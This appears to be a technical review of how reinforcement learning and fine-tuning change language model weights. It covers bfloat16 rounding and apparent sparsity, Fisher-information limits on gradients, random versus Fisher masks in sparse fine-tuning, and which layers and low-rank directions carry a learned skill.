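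The training text could also matter by making the steps more or less consistent. A weight of 0.02 needs about 26 steps if they all go in the same direction, but about 680 if each goes up or down at random, because the typical distance then grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Demonstrations in an unfamiliar style might push weights in the same direction for longer than the model's own answers do. That would reconcile the on-policy and rounding explanations, but it is a guess. In the most relevant experiment, Miahi and Belilovsky trained the model on answers written by a copy of it up to 31 steps old, and more than 98.5% of the weights still stayed the same at each step. A copy that recent is still very similar to the current model, so the result is only weak evidence about text from a different source.

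### No clear boundary around a subnetwork

With a different threshold, there may be no subnetwork at all. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. No weight moved that far in either of two reinforcement learning runs, one using full fine-tuning on a 14-billion-weight model and the other using LoRA on a 32-billion-weight model. Verma concludes that the update consists of tiny shifts spread across the model, with no separate subnetwork.

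Verma's result is consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' count because its threshold is much higher. In a matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold would be 0.0002, or 20 times Mukherjee and colleagues' tolerance. The full fine-tuning run lasted 200 steps, so at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a weight would only just reach the threshold if it took a full step in the same direction every time. Verma's result shows that the changed weights had not moved far. Some of them may differ from their "unchanged" neighbours only because they are smaller in magnitude or started closer to a rounding boundary.

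### Does the pretrained network steer the update?

Zhu and colleagues accept that bfloat16 makes updates look sparser than they are, but they argue that it exaggerates a real tendency of reinforcement learning to change certain weights more than others. Their explanation has three parts, which they call "gates".

The first gate limits the size of each step. On-policy training reweights answers that the model already gives, so its output probabilities change little at a time. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights, the KL divergence between the new and old outputs is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $F$ is the full matrix of Fisher information. If this divergence is at most $K$, and the Fisher information is at least $\mu$ in every direction the update can take, then

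$$\|\Delta\| \lesssim \sqrt{2K/\mu}.$$

The second gate concerns where the step changes the weights. A method called singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. Zhu and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning avoids the strongest patterns, where a small change would sharply alter the model's behaviour, and acts elsewhere. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

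Their measurements fit the second gate. After reinforcement learning, the patterns had almost the same strengths as in the original model, and the strongest had barely changed direction. Supervised fine-tuning altered both much more. The same difference appeared in two 14-billion-weight models that performed about equally well on mathematics, so it does not simply reflect how much each model had learned.

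For the second gate, Zhu and colleagues prove that no pattern's strength can change by more than the size of the update, and that a small update can rotate the strongest patterns only slightly. These limits hold for any small update, whether or not it came from reinforcement learning. They explain why reinforcement learning preserves the original structure, but they do not show that it steers around that structure.

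The positions of the changed weights are also hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest patterns and called the largest entries in the result "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed fewer of these than expected by chance, and more of the weights that were small in the original matrix. Most of the principal weights that did change were also small in the original matrix. But the rounding rule would make small weights more likely to change even without any steering.

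They then tested the geometric account by rotating the value and output matrices of one layer's attention heads by matching amounts before training. If $R$ is the rotation, the value matrix contributes a factor $R$ to each head's output and the output matrix contributes $R^\top$. Since $RR^\top$ is the identity, the layer computes exactly what it did before. After training, the positions of the changed weights in that layer matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance, while the match in the unrotated layers remained high.

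So the positions of the changed weights depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged, not only on what the network computes. But rotating a matrix also changes which entries are large or small, so an explanation based only on rounding would predict the same loss of overlap. Zhu and colleagues object that rounding cannot be the main cause because their training program keeps its optimizer state in 32 bits. Miahi and Belilovsky's results weaken this argument, since more than 99.4% of bfloat16 weights stayed the same at each step in a run with 32-bit master weights. Measuring how far small and large master weights move would distinguish the two explanations much better than comparing rounded values.

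### A limit on the gradient

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, offer an explanation that does not depend on rounding for why learning concentrates in some weights. For a model that gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, let $h_i$ be the rate at which $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ changes with weight $i$. The weight's Fisher information is the average of $h_i^2$ over the model's own answers, $F_i = \mathbb{E}[h_i^2]$.

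In reinforcement learning, the average gradient for weight $i$ is $\mathbb{E}[r\,h_i]$, where $r$ is the reward. Probabilities always add up to one, so $h_i$ averages to zero for each prompt. Subtracting the prompt's average reward $\bar r$ therefore changes nothing, and the gradient is $g_i = \mathbb{E}[(r-\bar r)\,h_i]$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(r-\bar r)^2]}\,\sqrt{F_i}.$$

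In on-policy reinforcement learning, the size of a weight's average gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square sensitivity of the answer's log-probability to that weight. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the standard deviation is at most one half. A weight that barely affects the probabilities of the model's own answers must therefore have a small average gradient.

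Zhang and colleagues derive the same kind of limit for supervised fine-tuning, but there the first factor measures how far the demonstrations are from what the model would write. If a prompt's only demonstration is an answer with a probability of one in a thousand under the model, the factor is $\sqrt{999}$, or about 32. Long demonstrations can have far lower probabilities, which make the limit too loose to restrict the gradient much. The limit gives one precise sense in which training on text that is already likely under the model restrains the gradient.

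They also examine why so many weights have low Fisher information. At each token, the contribution to a weight's Fisher information is the variance of the weight's effects on the scores of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally hardly changes the choice between them, so the contribution is small. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average contribution was 16% of what it would have been if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, and 4% after 1,000 steps of training. Changing a weight evidently tends to affect the scores of the likely tokens in similar ways.

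The Fisher limit is informative in practice. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47.4% of the weights in the top 1% by gradient size. But Zhang and colleagues note that their result applies to the average gradient at a single step, not to the accumulated weight update. Adam makes the two differ more, because the size of its steps depends little on the size of the gradient. The Fisher limit alone therefore does not explain which stored values change, though it may explain which weights can do most to raise the reward.

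### Unchanged in storage is not irrelevant to the skill

Much of Mukherjee and colleagues' paper holds up. Reinforcement learning leaves far more stored values unchanged than supervised fine-tuning, by both their count and the stricter one. The changed weights are spread across nearly all the matrices, and training only those weights matches the full run's accuracy. Training on the model's own text probably contributes to the sparsity, but its effect still needs to be separated from that of the learning rate.

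One study compared 21 saved versions of a PRIME model, found that 72% of the weights were identical in all of them, and concluded that those weights had received no updates during training. Miahi and Belilovsky's dense gradients and Hu and colleagues' 32-bit measurements show why unchanged stored values can't support that conclusion.

Even a correct list of changed values would not locate the skill. Copying all the changed values onto the starting model reproduces the stored model exactly, so they form a sufficient region by construction, but there is no evidence that the skill depends on all of them. By Zhu and colleagues' count, they make up 8% to 64% of the weights, at least 800 times the density of the RoBERTa grafts. Shiromani randomly dropped 90% of one reinforcement learning update and rescaled the rest, with little effect on the model's output probabilities.

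The model still uses the unchanged weights, just as it uses the weights outside a graft. They include most of the large weights, whose stored values are the hardest to change.

Changes to the master weights that are individually too small to appear in bfloat16 could together affect the output of a model that ran in 32 bits. Suppose an output has 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, and training raises each of its weights by 0.00004 from a value near 0.02 that bfloat16 can store exactly. The output rises by about 0.16 in 32 bits but doesn't change in bfloat16, because every weight rounds back to its old value.

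The evidence is mixed on whether the steps that rounding suppresses would improve training. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training directly in bfloat16, without master weights, requires a higher learning rate to make up for the suppressed steps, so those steps would evidently have helped to reduce the loss. But Zhu and colleagues report that in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, training in 32 bits made the updates dense without improving performance on the task.

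## Training only a chosen subset of weights

Mukherjee and colleagues matched a full reinforcement learning run by training only the weights that an earlier run had changed. That result shows those weights are special only if other subsets would have done worse. Researchers can check this with sparse fine-tuning, in which they train a small share of the weights and freeze the rest. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained 20 random 1% subsets of the weights in small Qwen2.5 models and found that nearly all of them matched full training. Zhang and colleagues found that random subsets did far worse than subsets with high Fisher information, but they trained both at the same low learning rate, which probably explains much of the gap.

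### Ways to choose the subset

Sparse fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and applies a mask to every training step. If $u_t$ is the step that the optimizer would normally take at time $t$, the weights follow

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \gamma \odot u_t, \qquad \theta_0 = \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Training leaves weights outside the mask unchanged. The original aim was to save storage, because a developer who adapts one model to many tasks needs to store only the changed weights and their positions for each task. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning* (Guo, Rush and Kim, 2020) cut the storage per task for the larger BERT model from 1,297 megabytes to 13.6.

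Diff pruning learns the mask and the weight changes together, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues trained a mask that could only switch existing changes on or off. The change is $\delta = z \odot w$, where $z$ is a soft mask and $w$ holds the changes before masking, and training penalizes the expected number of nonzero entries. Guo and colleagues then keep the largest 0.5% of the changes and train those a little further. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, this method averaged 79.4. A version that also encourages whole matrices to stay unchanged averaged 80.6, the same as full fine-tuning. When they instead fine-tuned all the weights, kept the 0.5% that had moved most and continued training those, the average was 75.5.

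Two later methods, composable sparse fine-tuning and Lottery Ticket Adaptation, also pick the weights that moved most in a first run, but reset them to their pretrained values before training them again. Other methods choose the weights before any training. *BitFit* trains only the biases. The FISH Mask, which Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021) introduced in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, selects the weights with the highest Fisher information, estimated from about 1,000 examples. Training 0.5% of BERT-large's weights this way gave an average of 82.6 on GLUE, against 82.5 for full fine-tuning. This average is not comparable with BitFit's because the two papers score GLUE differently. Child-Tuning, from *Raise a Child in Large Language Model* (2021), has a version that also selects weights by Fisher information. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on four pretrained models, by an average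 of 0.5 to 8.6 points.

Computing Fisher information takes extra passes through the data, but *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that the squared gradients an optimizer already stores can be used to rank weights about as well. The paper tested this by resetting half of a fine-tuned model's weights, not by training a subset. Speed is a bigger obstacle. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that current hardware handles scattered weights inefficiently and that the FISH Mask generally performs worse than LoRA.

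### Early comparisons with random subsets

If the choice of weights matters, training a random subset of equal size should work less well, and in early experiments it did. Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained a random 0.09% of the smaller BERT's weights, the same number as it has biases. This averaged 78.5 on GLUE, against 82.4 for training the biases and 82.3 for full fine-tuning. Sung and colleagues found a similar gap at 0.5% density, where random masks averaged 76.8 and Fisher masks 82.6. The gap was widest on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where random masks scored 43.2 and Fisher masks 61.6.

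Even in these results, training a random subset of weights helps a good deal. Training only the new classification layer, with BERT unchanged, gives an average score of 62.1. Relative to that baseline, Ben-Zaken and colleagues' random subset achieved about 81% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

The comparisons may also have been unfair to random masks. Sung and colleagues tried the same three learning rates for both kinds of mask, none above $10^{-4}$, but tried rates up to $10^{-3}$ when they trained only the biases.

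### Fewer weights need larger steps

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, used random masks to choose which weights to train in the query and value matrices of OPT language models. They trained on 1,000 examples for each of 11 tasks and searched learning rates up to $10^{-1}$, high enough to make ordinary fine-tuning diverge. The table gives average scores, with the approximate number of trained weights in brackets. Density is the share of the whole model's weights that were trained.

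| Model | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% density | 0.01% density | 0.001% density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 62.4 | 62.1 (125,000) | 60.6 (12,500) | 57.0 (1,250) |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.2 | 70.9 (1.3 million) | 70.3 (130,000) | 66.7 (13,000) |
| OPT-13B | 75.8 | 75.8 (13 million) | 76.1 (1.3 million) | 75.2 (130,000) |

Xu and Zhang point out that larger models tolerate sparser masks. This may be because the number of trained weights matters more than their share of the model. In all three models, training about 130,000 randomly chosen weights comes within a point of full fine-tuning. Training about 13,000 falls more than a point short in the two smaller models, and the largest model was not tested with so few.

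Training fewer weights calls for a higher learning rate because each weight has to move further. Suppose an output has 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, and the task requires the output to rise by 4.096. Each weight needs to move by 0.001 if all of them can change, but by about 0.1 if only 41 can, a density of 1%. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however many other weights are moving, so the sparse run needs either a hundred times as many steps or a hundred times the learning rate. The higher rate is safe because 41 weights taking large steps shift the output no more than 4,096 weights taking small ones.

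Xu and Zhang prove a version of this for linear regression. As the mask gets sparser, the curvature of the loss falls roughly in proportion to the density, which raises the highest stable learning rate. The solution also lies further from the starting point. They measured both effects in OPT models too. For Llama 2-7B on SST-2 film reviews, the best learning rate was $10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning, $10^{-4}$ at 1% density, $10^{-3}$ at 0.1% and $10^{-2}$ at 0.01%, exactly as the one-output example predicts. Accuracy was 94.7% with full fine-tuning and 95.4% or 95.5% with each mask. On other tasks, the best rates followed the prediction less closely.

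They also trained for longer at a low learning rate, and accuracy on SST-2 kept rising. A sparse run at a low rate therefore fails because it stops too early, not because the chosen weights can't learn the task.

The match with full fine-tuning has limits. On WSC, one of the 11 tasks, most methods scored exactly 63.5%, which suggests that the models learned nothing and gave the same answer to every question. The gap between sparse and full fine-tuning also widens with more training data. With all 27,300 training examples of MultiRC, a reading test, OPT-1.3B scored 81.2% when fully fine-tuned, 80.1% when only a random 0.1% of its weights were trained, and 74.5% with 0.01%. Masks made of whole columns did worse than scattered masks of the same size.

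### Twenty random subsets

Adewuyi and colleagues extended the test to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems and on sorting lists of names, for 100 to 150 steps. Each random mask selected the same share of weights from every matrix. They drew 20 masks per setting at a density of 1%, and nearly every mask did as well as full training or better.

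They report that pairs of masks had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.005 and conclude that no single privileged subnetwork exists. The low overlap is not itself a discovery about the models, because it follows from drawing the masks at random. Two random masks of density $p$ share a fraction $p^2$ of all weights and together cover $2p - p^2$, so their expected Jaccard similarity is

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p},$$

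or 0.005 at $p = 0.01$. The informative part is that such different masks all succeeded. In the smaller model, two of them share about 49,000 weights, a density of 0.01%, and random subsets of that size learned much less. About 82% of the weights appear in none of the 20 masks, yet leaving them frozen did no harm.

This rules out a small set of weights that every successful run must train, but it doesn't show that all weights are equally useful. Even if the task could be learned only by training weights from a particular 5% of the model, a random 1% mask on the smaller model would include about 245,000 of those weights.

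Performance held up down to a density of about 0.05% and dropped sharply at 0.01% (49,000 weights in the smaller model and 150,000 in the larger). Sparse runs also collapsed more often than full ones. Adewuyi and colleagues, like Xu and Zhang, had to raise the learning rate, from $10^{-6}$ for full training to $10^{-4}$ at 1% density and $10^{-3}$ at 0.1%.

### Why might random subsets be enough?

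Adewuyi and colleagues explain the result by arguing that each training step needs only a few independent directions. They start from Zhu and colleagues' limit on each reinforcement learning step, which keeps the KL divergence, about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$ for an update $\Delta$, small. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

- A small number $r$ of directions accounts for nearly all of the Fisher information, so changes in other directions barely affect the output.
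- Each direction spreads evenly over the weights. If there are $d$ weights, no entry of a direction (scaled to length 1) exceeds $\mu/\sqrt{d}$, for some modest constant $\mu$.
- Steps are small enough for the quadratic formula to hold.

If so, a random subset with sufficiently more than $r$ weights partly covers every important direction, and training can reproduce nearly any useful step by moving those weights further. This would explain why so many different subsets succeed.

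The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. To estimate $r$, Adewuyi and colleagues collected the gradients from 150 training steps and found an effective rank of about 44. The rank of 150 gradients is at most 150, so this measurement could not have detected a much higher one. They say the number of weights required grows like $r \log r$, which for $r = 44$ is under 200, ignoring constant factors, yet performance had already dropped at 49,000 weights.

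Part of the mismatch may come from the side effects of large steps. A random subset of density $p$ needs an update with about $1/p$ times the squared length to have the same intended effect as updating all the weights. At 0.01% density that factor is 10,000, and the update's effects in the supposedly negligible directions grow with it. The important directions may also change during training, so a full run needs many more of them than a single step. This would fit Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that finished updates have almost full rank.

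Measurements by Zhang and colleagues count against the second assumption, at least in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. If every direction were spread out as assumed, no weight could have more than $\mu^2$ times the average Fisher information, because

$$F_{ii} = \sum_j \lambda_j v_{ji}^2 \le \frac{\mu^2}{d}\sum_j \lambda_j,$$

where $v_j$ are the directions, $\lambda_j$ their shares of the Fisher information, and the last sum divided by $d$ is the average over weights. But the averages that Zhang and colleagues report for the starting model imply that the top 0.05% of weights hold about 80% of the total. Those weights have some 1,600 times the average, so $\mu$ would have to be at least 40, whereas a perfectly even spread gives 1.

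The explanation also relies on a limit specific to reinforcement learning, but Xu and Zhang got similar results from supervised fine-tuning. Both experiments used a pretrained model. When Sung and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch, a fixed Fisher mask with 0.5% of the weights reached only 78.5% accuracy, against 93.9% for full training. Letting the mask change after every pass through the data raised this to 90.5%. So whether training almost any subset works probably depends on how much the network can already do.

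### Fisher masks against random masks

Zhang and colleagues did find that the choice of weights mattered a lot. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They tested masks that selected the weights with the highest Fisher information before training against two random masks, with four runs per condition. The starting model scored 22.7% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and full training raised this to 56.4%.

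| Density | Fisher mask | Random masks | Gain recovered, Fisher | Gain recovered, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7 | 23.2 | 80% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 51.4 | 23.9 | 85% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 54.0 | 26.4 | 93% | 11% |
| 1% | 55.0 | 31.1 | 96% | 25% |
| 5% | 56.0 | 47.6 | 99% | 74% |

The pattern was similar when a student model learned from a teacher's feedback on its own answers. When only 0.5% of the weights were trained, students with random masks scored 15.1% on a set of 30 competition problems, no better than the starting score of 16.3%. When 5% were trained, random masks trailed Fisher masks by only 2.5 points.

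Zhang and colleagues found little sign that a mask chosen at the start becomes outdated as the model changes. After 1,000 steps of full training, 71% to 74% of the weights that had ranked highest in Fisher information still did.

At 1% density, random masks matched full training in one experiment but recovered a quarter of the gain in the other. The two set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Adewuyi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
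|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Training steps | 100 to 150 | 1,000 |
| Learning rate, all weights | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learning rate, random 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Random masks at 1% density | 20 per setting | 2 |

The learning rate is the most likely cause, since the models are close in size and come from the same developer. Adewuyi and colleagues raised the rate a hundredfold for the 1% masks, while Zhang and colleagues did not raise it. With AdamW, a weight that takes full steps in one direction moves about 0.01 in 100 steps at the higher rate, but only 0.0005 in 1,000 steps at the lower rate. The weights chosen by random masks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could therefore move only about a twentieth as far.

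A low learning rate is much less of a problem for Fisher masks because they select sensitive weights, so each step changes the model's output far more than it otherwise would at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues measured about 700 times as much Fisher information in the top 1% of weights as in the rest. Fisher information averages a squared effect, so a step of a given size changes the log-probabilities about 27 times as much for a typical weight in the top 1% as for one outside it.

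These results are compatible because random subsets can learn the tasks if the learning rate is high enough, while sensitive subsets learn them faster at an ordinary rate. Zhang and colleagues make no stronger claim about location, writing that the subset that supports learning "need not be unique".

None of these studies compared Fisher and random masks on the same model after tuning the learning rate separately for each mask, so it is still unclear whether Fisher masks would keep an advantage. The comparison would be most informative at densities below 0.05%, where random masks fail even after tuning. If a Fisher mask succeeded at 0.01%, it would show that some small subsets can learn what most others of their size cannot.

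### Learning a skill and locating it

Mukherjee and colleagues' retraining result does not show that the skill belongs to the weights their first run had changed, because Adewuyi and colleagues got comparable results on other models with subsets that no earlier run had selected. The same caution applies when a run succeeds by training only biases, weights chosen by a Fisher mask, or regions identified by grafting.

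When developers train only the weights selected by a mask, all the changes fall inside the mask. Reverting those changes removes everything the model learned in that training, and copying them onto the pretrained model restores it, so the masked region is both necessary and sufficient for that model's new skill. But a different random mask would have produced an equally good model with the skill in almost entirely different weights, so the location of the update is a property of that training run rather than of the task.

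Results from sparse training don't show where a skill sits after ordinary fine-tuning, which has no mask limiting the weights it updates. Grafting a random 1% of the fine-tuned weights onto pretrained RoBERTa left it at chance on QNLI. But when Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained a random 0.09% of the smaller BERT's weights along with a new classification layer, the model reached 87.8% on the same task, compared with 68.7% when only the classification layer was trained. The trained weights could change as much as the task required, whereas the grafted weights carried only a small part of the change made by full fine-tuning.

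Ordinary fine-tuning could still favour particular weights, even if training many others would have worked. Some weights get larger gradients than others, and Zhang and colleagues found that Fisher information predicts fairly well which ones. To learn whether the finished skill depends on those weights, researchers have to graft or revert parts of the update that ordinary fine-tuning produced.

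## Layers, components and directions that carry the skill

After a mask selects a set of weights, researchers can check which layers and matrices contain them. He and colleagues found learned masks concentrated in layer normalization, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly changes those weights. The number format probably explains much of this difference. More fundamentally, a very simple change to a matrix can alter every entry, so a list of weights may be a poor way to describe where a skill is located.

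### Where the selected weights lie

He and colleagues sorted the weights in their 1% masks by layer and component. In RoBERTa-base, layer normalization was much more heavily represented than any other component. The layers varied from task to task, though early ones seldom appeared. The pattern was the same in GPT-2 XL and the CLIP image models. They suggest that fine-tuning data differ statistically from pretraining data, and that the normalization weights adjust to the difference.

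They write that most of the localized regions concentrate in layer normalization, but most of the selected weights can't be there. RoBERTa-base's 12 layers contain 36,864 normalization weights (two normalizations per layer, each with 768 gains and 768 biases), while a 1% mask selects about 850,000 weights. Even if the mask included every normalization weight, more than 95% of its weights would be elsewhere. The reported percentages are probably the share of each component's weights that the mask selects, which would be high for the few normalization weights and low for the much larger matrices.

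The masks that Panigrahi and colleagues learned are a hundred times sparser, so normalization weights could make up a large part of them. Most of the selected weights are in the value matrices of attention, the matrices that expand the vector in the feed-forward layers, and layer normalization. The value matrices hold 8% of the weights that fine-tuning could change and the expanding matrices 33%, so even a random mask would put about two fifths of its weights there. The prominence of normalization is more surprising, because it holds only 0.04% and a random mask of 8,500 weights would contain about four of its weights. For most tasks, though not AG News, the selected weights lie mainly in the middle layers, but those in normalization are spread evenly over all layers.

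A mask search may favour normalization simply because each of its weights does so much. Let $\hat{x}$ be a normalized vector, $g$ the gains and $W$ the matrix that reads the result, so that the output is $W(g \odot \hat{x})$. Raising one gain $g_j$ by $\delta$ shifts the output by

$$\delta\,\hat{x}_j\,W_{:,j},$$

where $W_{:,j}$ is column $j$ of the matrix. To get the same shift by editing the matrix, one would have to change the whole column, which in RoBERTa-base has at least 768 entries. A search with a limited number of weights to spend gets more from a gain than from almost any single matrix entry. This explanation doesn't exclude the one that He and colleagues offer. Grafting only the normalization weights of a fully fine-tuned model would show how much of the skill they restore by themselves.

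### Why reinforcement learning seems to skip normalization

Reinforcement learning changes some weights in almost every part of the model outside layer normalization. Hu and colleagues found that each update changed at least one value in more than 94% of the model's tensors (stored arrays, such as one matrix). Their main test model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks (the experts). Even so, 98% of the expert tensors changed at each of ten successive updates, and only 14 never changed.

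Normalization gains are often near 1, much larger than most matrix entries. By the rule of thumb Miahi and Belilovsky use, a weight near 1 needs more than a thousand full steps in one direction before its bfloat16 value changes. Rounding alone could therefore make the gains look frozen.

The optimizer probably contributes too. The RoBERTa models behind the learned masks were trained with SGD, whose steps grow with the gradient, and a normalization gain may well have a large gradient because it affects a whole column. Adam's steps are roughly the same size for every weight, so in relative terms they change a gain of 1 fifty times less than a matrix entry of 0.02, even in 32 bits. Reading the normalization weights from the 32-bit master copy would separate the optimizer's effect from that of lower precision.

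The skill seems not to depend on the changes reinforcement learning makes to normalization weights, biases and embeddings. In *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt several reasoning models from compressed versions of their updates, leaving all of these parameters at their starting values. The rebuilt models kept most of the gain.

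### Swapping blocks of layers

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Foresee*, located skills at a coarser scale by copying whole blocks. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher gives feedback on the student's own text. Restoring the original embeddings barely changed reasoning scores. To test the other components, they copied either the feed-forward or the attention updates from a sliding window of neighbouring layers into the base model, and tested each resulting model on 500 mathematics problems.

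Copying feed-forward updates helped more than copying attention updates, and copying middle layers helped more than copying those at either end. This pattern was nearly the same for reinforcement learning and distillation, but reinforcement learning had changed the bottom and top layers much more than distillation had, even though copying those layers helped least.

The windows are too wide to locate the skill much more precisely than "the middle". A full window covers 17 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, the main test model. Windows centred near the bottom are cut short, to as few as nine layers, so they may do poorly partly because they copy less of the update. That can't explain the decline near the top, where the windows keep their full width. Qwen3-8B's feed-forward layers also hold more than three times as many weights as its attention layers, which gives them an advantage in a comparison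 of whole blocks. Attention still matters, since Zhang, Yu and colleagues got worse results when they restored only the feed-forward or only the attention updates than when they restored both.

Still, the middle layers also stood out in Panigrahi and colleagues' masks, which came from a much smaller model, easier tasks and a different optimizer. The claim that the middle layers stand out has more varied support than any other claim about location in this literature, although AG News is an exception.

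### Dense in weights, simple in directions

Zhu and colleagues found that the weights reinforcement learning changes within a matrix form bands, with rows in the query, key and value matrices and columns in the output matrix. Each band corresponds to particular channels inside the attention heads. The bands appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed. Zhu and colleagues take them as a sign of the pretrained model's structure, though rows with smaller weights would also show more changes after rounding. Under either explanation, the bands suggest that single weights are too small a unit for describing these changes.

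Directions are a more general unit than rows and columns. Take this update to a 2 × 2 matrix:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.1 \\ 0.2 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every entry is nonzero, so the density is 100%. But for an input $(x_1, x_2)$, the update shifts the output by $0.1\,(x_1 - x_2)$ times $(1, 2)$. The shift depends only on the difference between the input's two parts and always lies along a single direction. The update therefore has rank one, where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output.

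A mask over single entries handles this update badly. For the input $(1, 1)$ the full update does nothing, because the difference is zero. Keeping only the bottom-left entry shifts the output by $(0, 0.2)$, an effect that the original never had. If one instead measures inputs along $(1, -1)$ and its perpendicular, and outputs along $(1, 2)$ and its perpendicular, the same update becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.32 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

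with a density of 25%.

A sparse update can still span many directions. Adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes only about 0.02% of its entries, but the update has rank 4,096, the highest possible.

### How many directions does reinforcement learning use?

Reinforcement learning updates appear to be sparse but nearly full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices in four models had average ranks between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. They conclude that the changed weights span almost everything the matrices can represent, unlike the updates that LoRA produces.

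Rank counts every direction equally, however weak it is. A singular value decomposition splits an update into rank-one patterns $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, each of which reads along $v_i$ and writes along $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. Suppose an update has one pattern of strength 1 and 4,095 of strength 0.001. Its rank is 4,096, but the strongest pattern accounts for 99.6% of its squared size. Rounding also adds small, irregular errors, so even an exactly rank-one update would probably have nearly full rank once stored in bfloat16.

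Cai and colleagues measured updates that fall between these extremes. In four reinforcement learning models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, the strongest 1% of patterns accounted for 61% to 78% of the squared size of the update, averaged over matrices. For on-policy distillation, the figure was 85% to 90%. When the researchers kept only the strongest 10% of patterns, the models recovered more than 95% of their full reasoning scores.

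The weak patterns also helped. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, restoring the strongest tenth of the patterns raised accuracy from 23.3% to 40.3%, while restoring only the weakest half raised it to about 30%. The weakest half gave about two fifths as much gain, even though it shares no patterns with the strongest tenth. Directions can be redundant, as weights can, so a few directions that are enough to restore a skill may not be the only ones that can.

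### Projecting an update onto the base model's directions

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose describing an update in the directions that the base model already uses. In their method, Subspace-Aligned Rewiring (SAR), they decompose each base matrix as $W_0 = U \Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are its input directions, the columns of $U$ its output directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ the strengths. They then reduce the update to its strongest patterns, $\Delta_k$, and compute

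$$M = U^\top \Delta_k V, \qquad W_{\text{SAR}} = W_0 + U M V^\top = U(\Sigma + M)V^\top.$$

In the base model, each input direction feeds only its own output direction. A diagonal entry of $M$ strengthens or weakens one of these connections. An off-diagonal entry $M_{ij}$ connects input direction $j$ to output direction $i$, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues call rewiring. They illustrate this with a triangle problem in which one direction detects the side lengths, another detects the angle, and new connections let the two together trigger the area formula. They did not look for such directions in a real model.

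They tested SAR on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and averaged over 32 answers to each problem. The rank column gives the share of the update's patterns they kept, chosen as the smallest share that preserved performance. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Rank kept | Test | Before RL | After RL | SAR | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 1% | AIME 2024 | 31.7 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 99% |
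| | | AIME 2025 | 24.0 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 89% |
| Polaris, 4B | 10% | AIME 2024 | 72.5 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 88% |
| | | AIME 2025 | 63.4 | 75.2 | 72.2 | 75% |
| OLMo-3.1 Think, 32B | 1% | AIME 2024 | 74.5 | 79.6 | 78.9 | 87% |
| | | AIME 2025 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 87% |
| OLMo-3.1 RL-Zero, 7B | 30% | AIME 2024 | 22.1 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 96% |
| | | AIME 2025 | 19.6 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 98% |

The 7B model is the only one whose reinforcement learning began from a plain base model, and it needed 30% of the patterns. The others had already been trained on worked examples of reasoning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning has to reorganize more of a model that is less prepared for the task. But the 7B model gained far more, 28 points on AIME 2024, so the size of the gain could also explain the difference.

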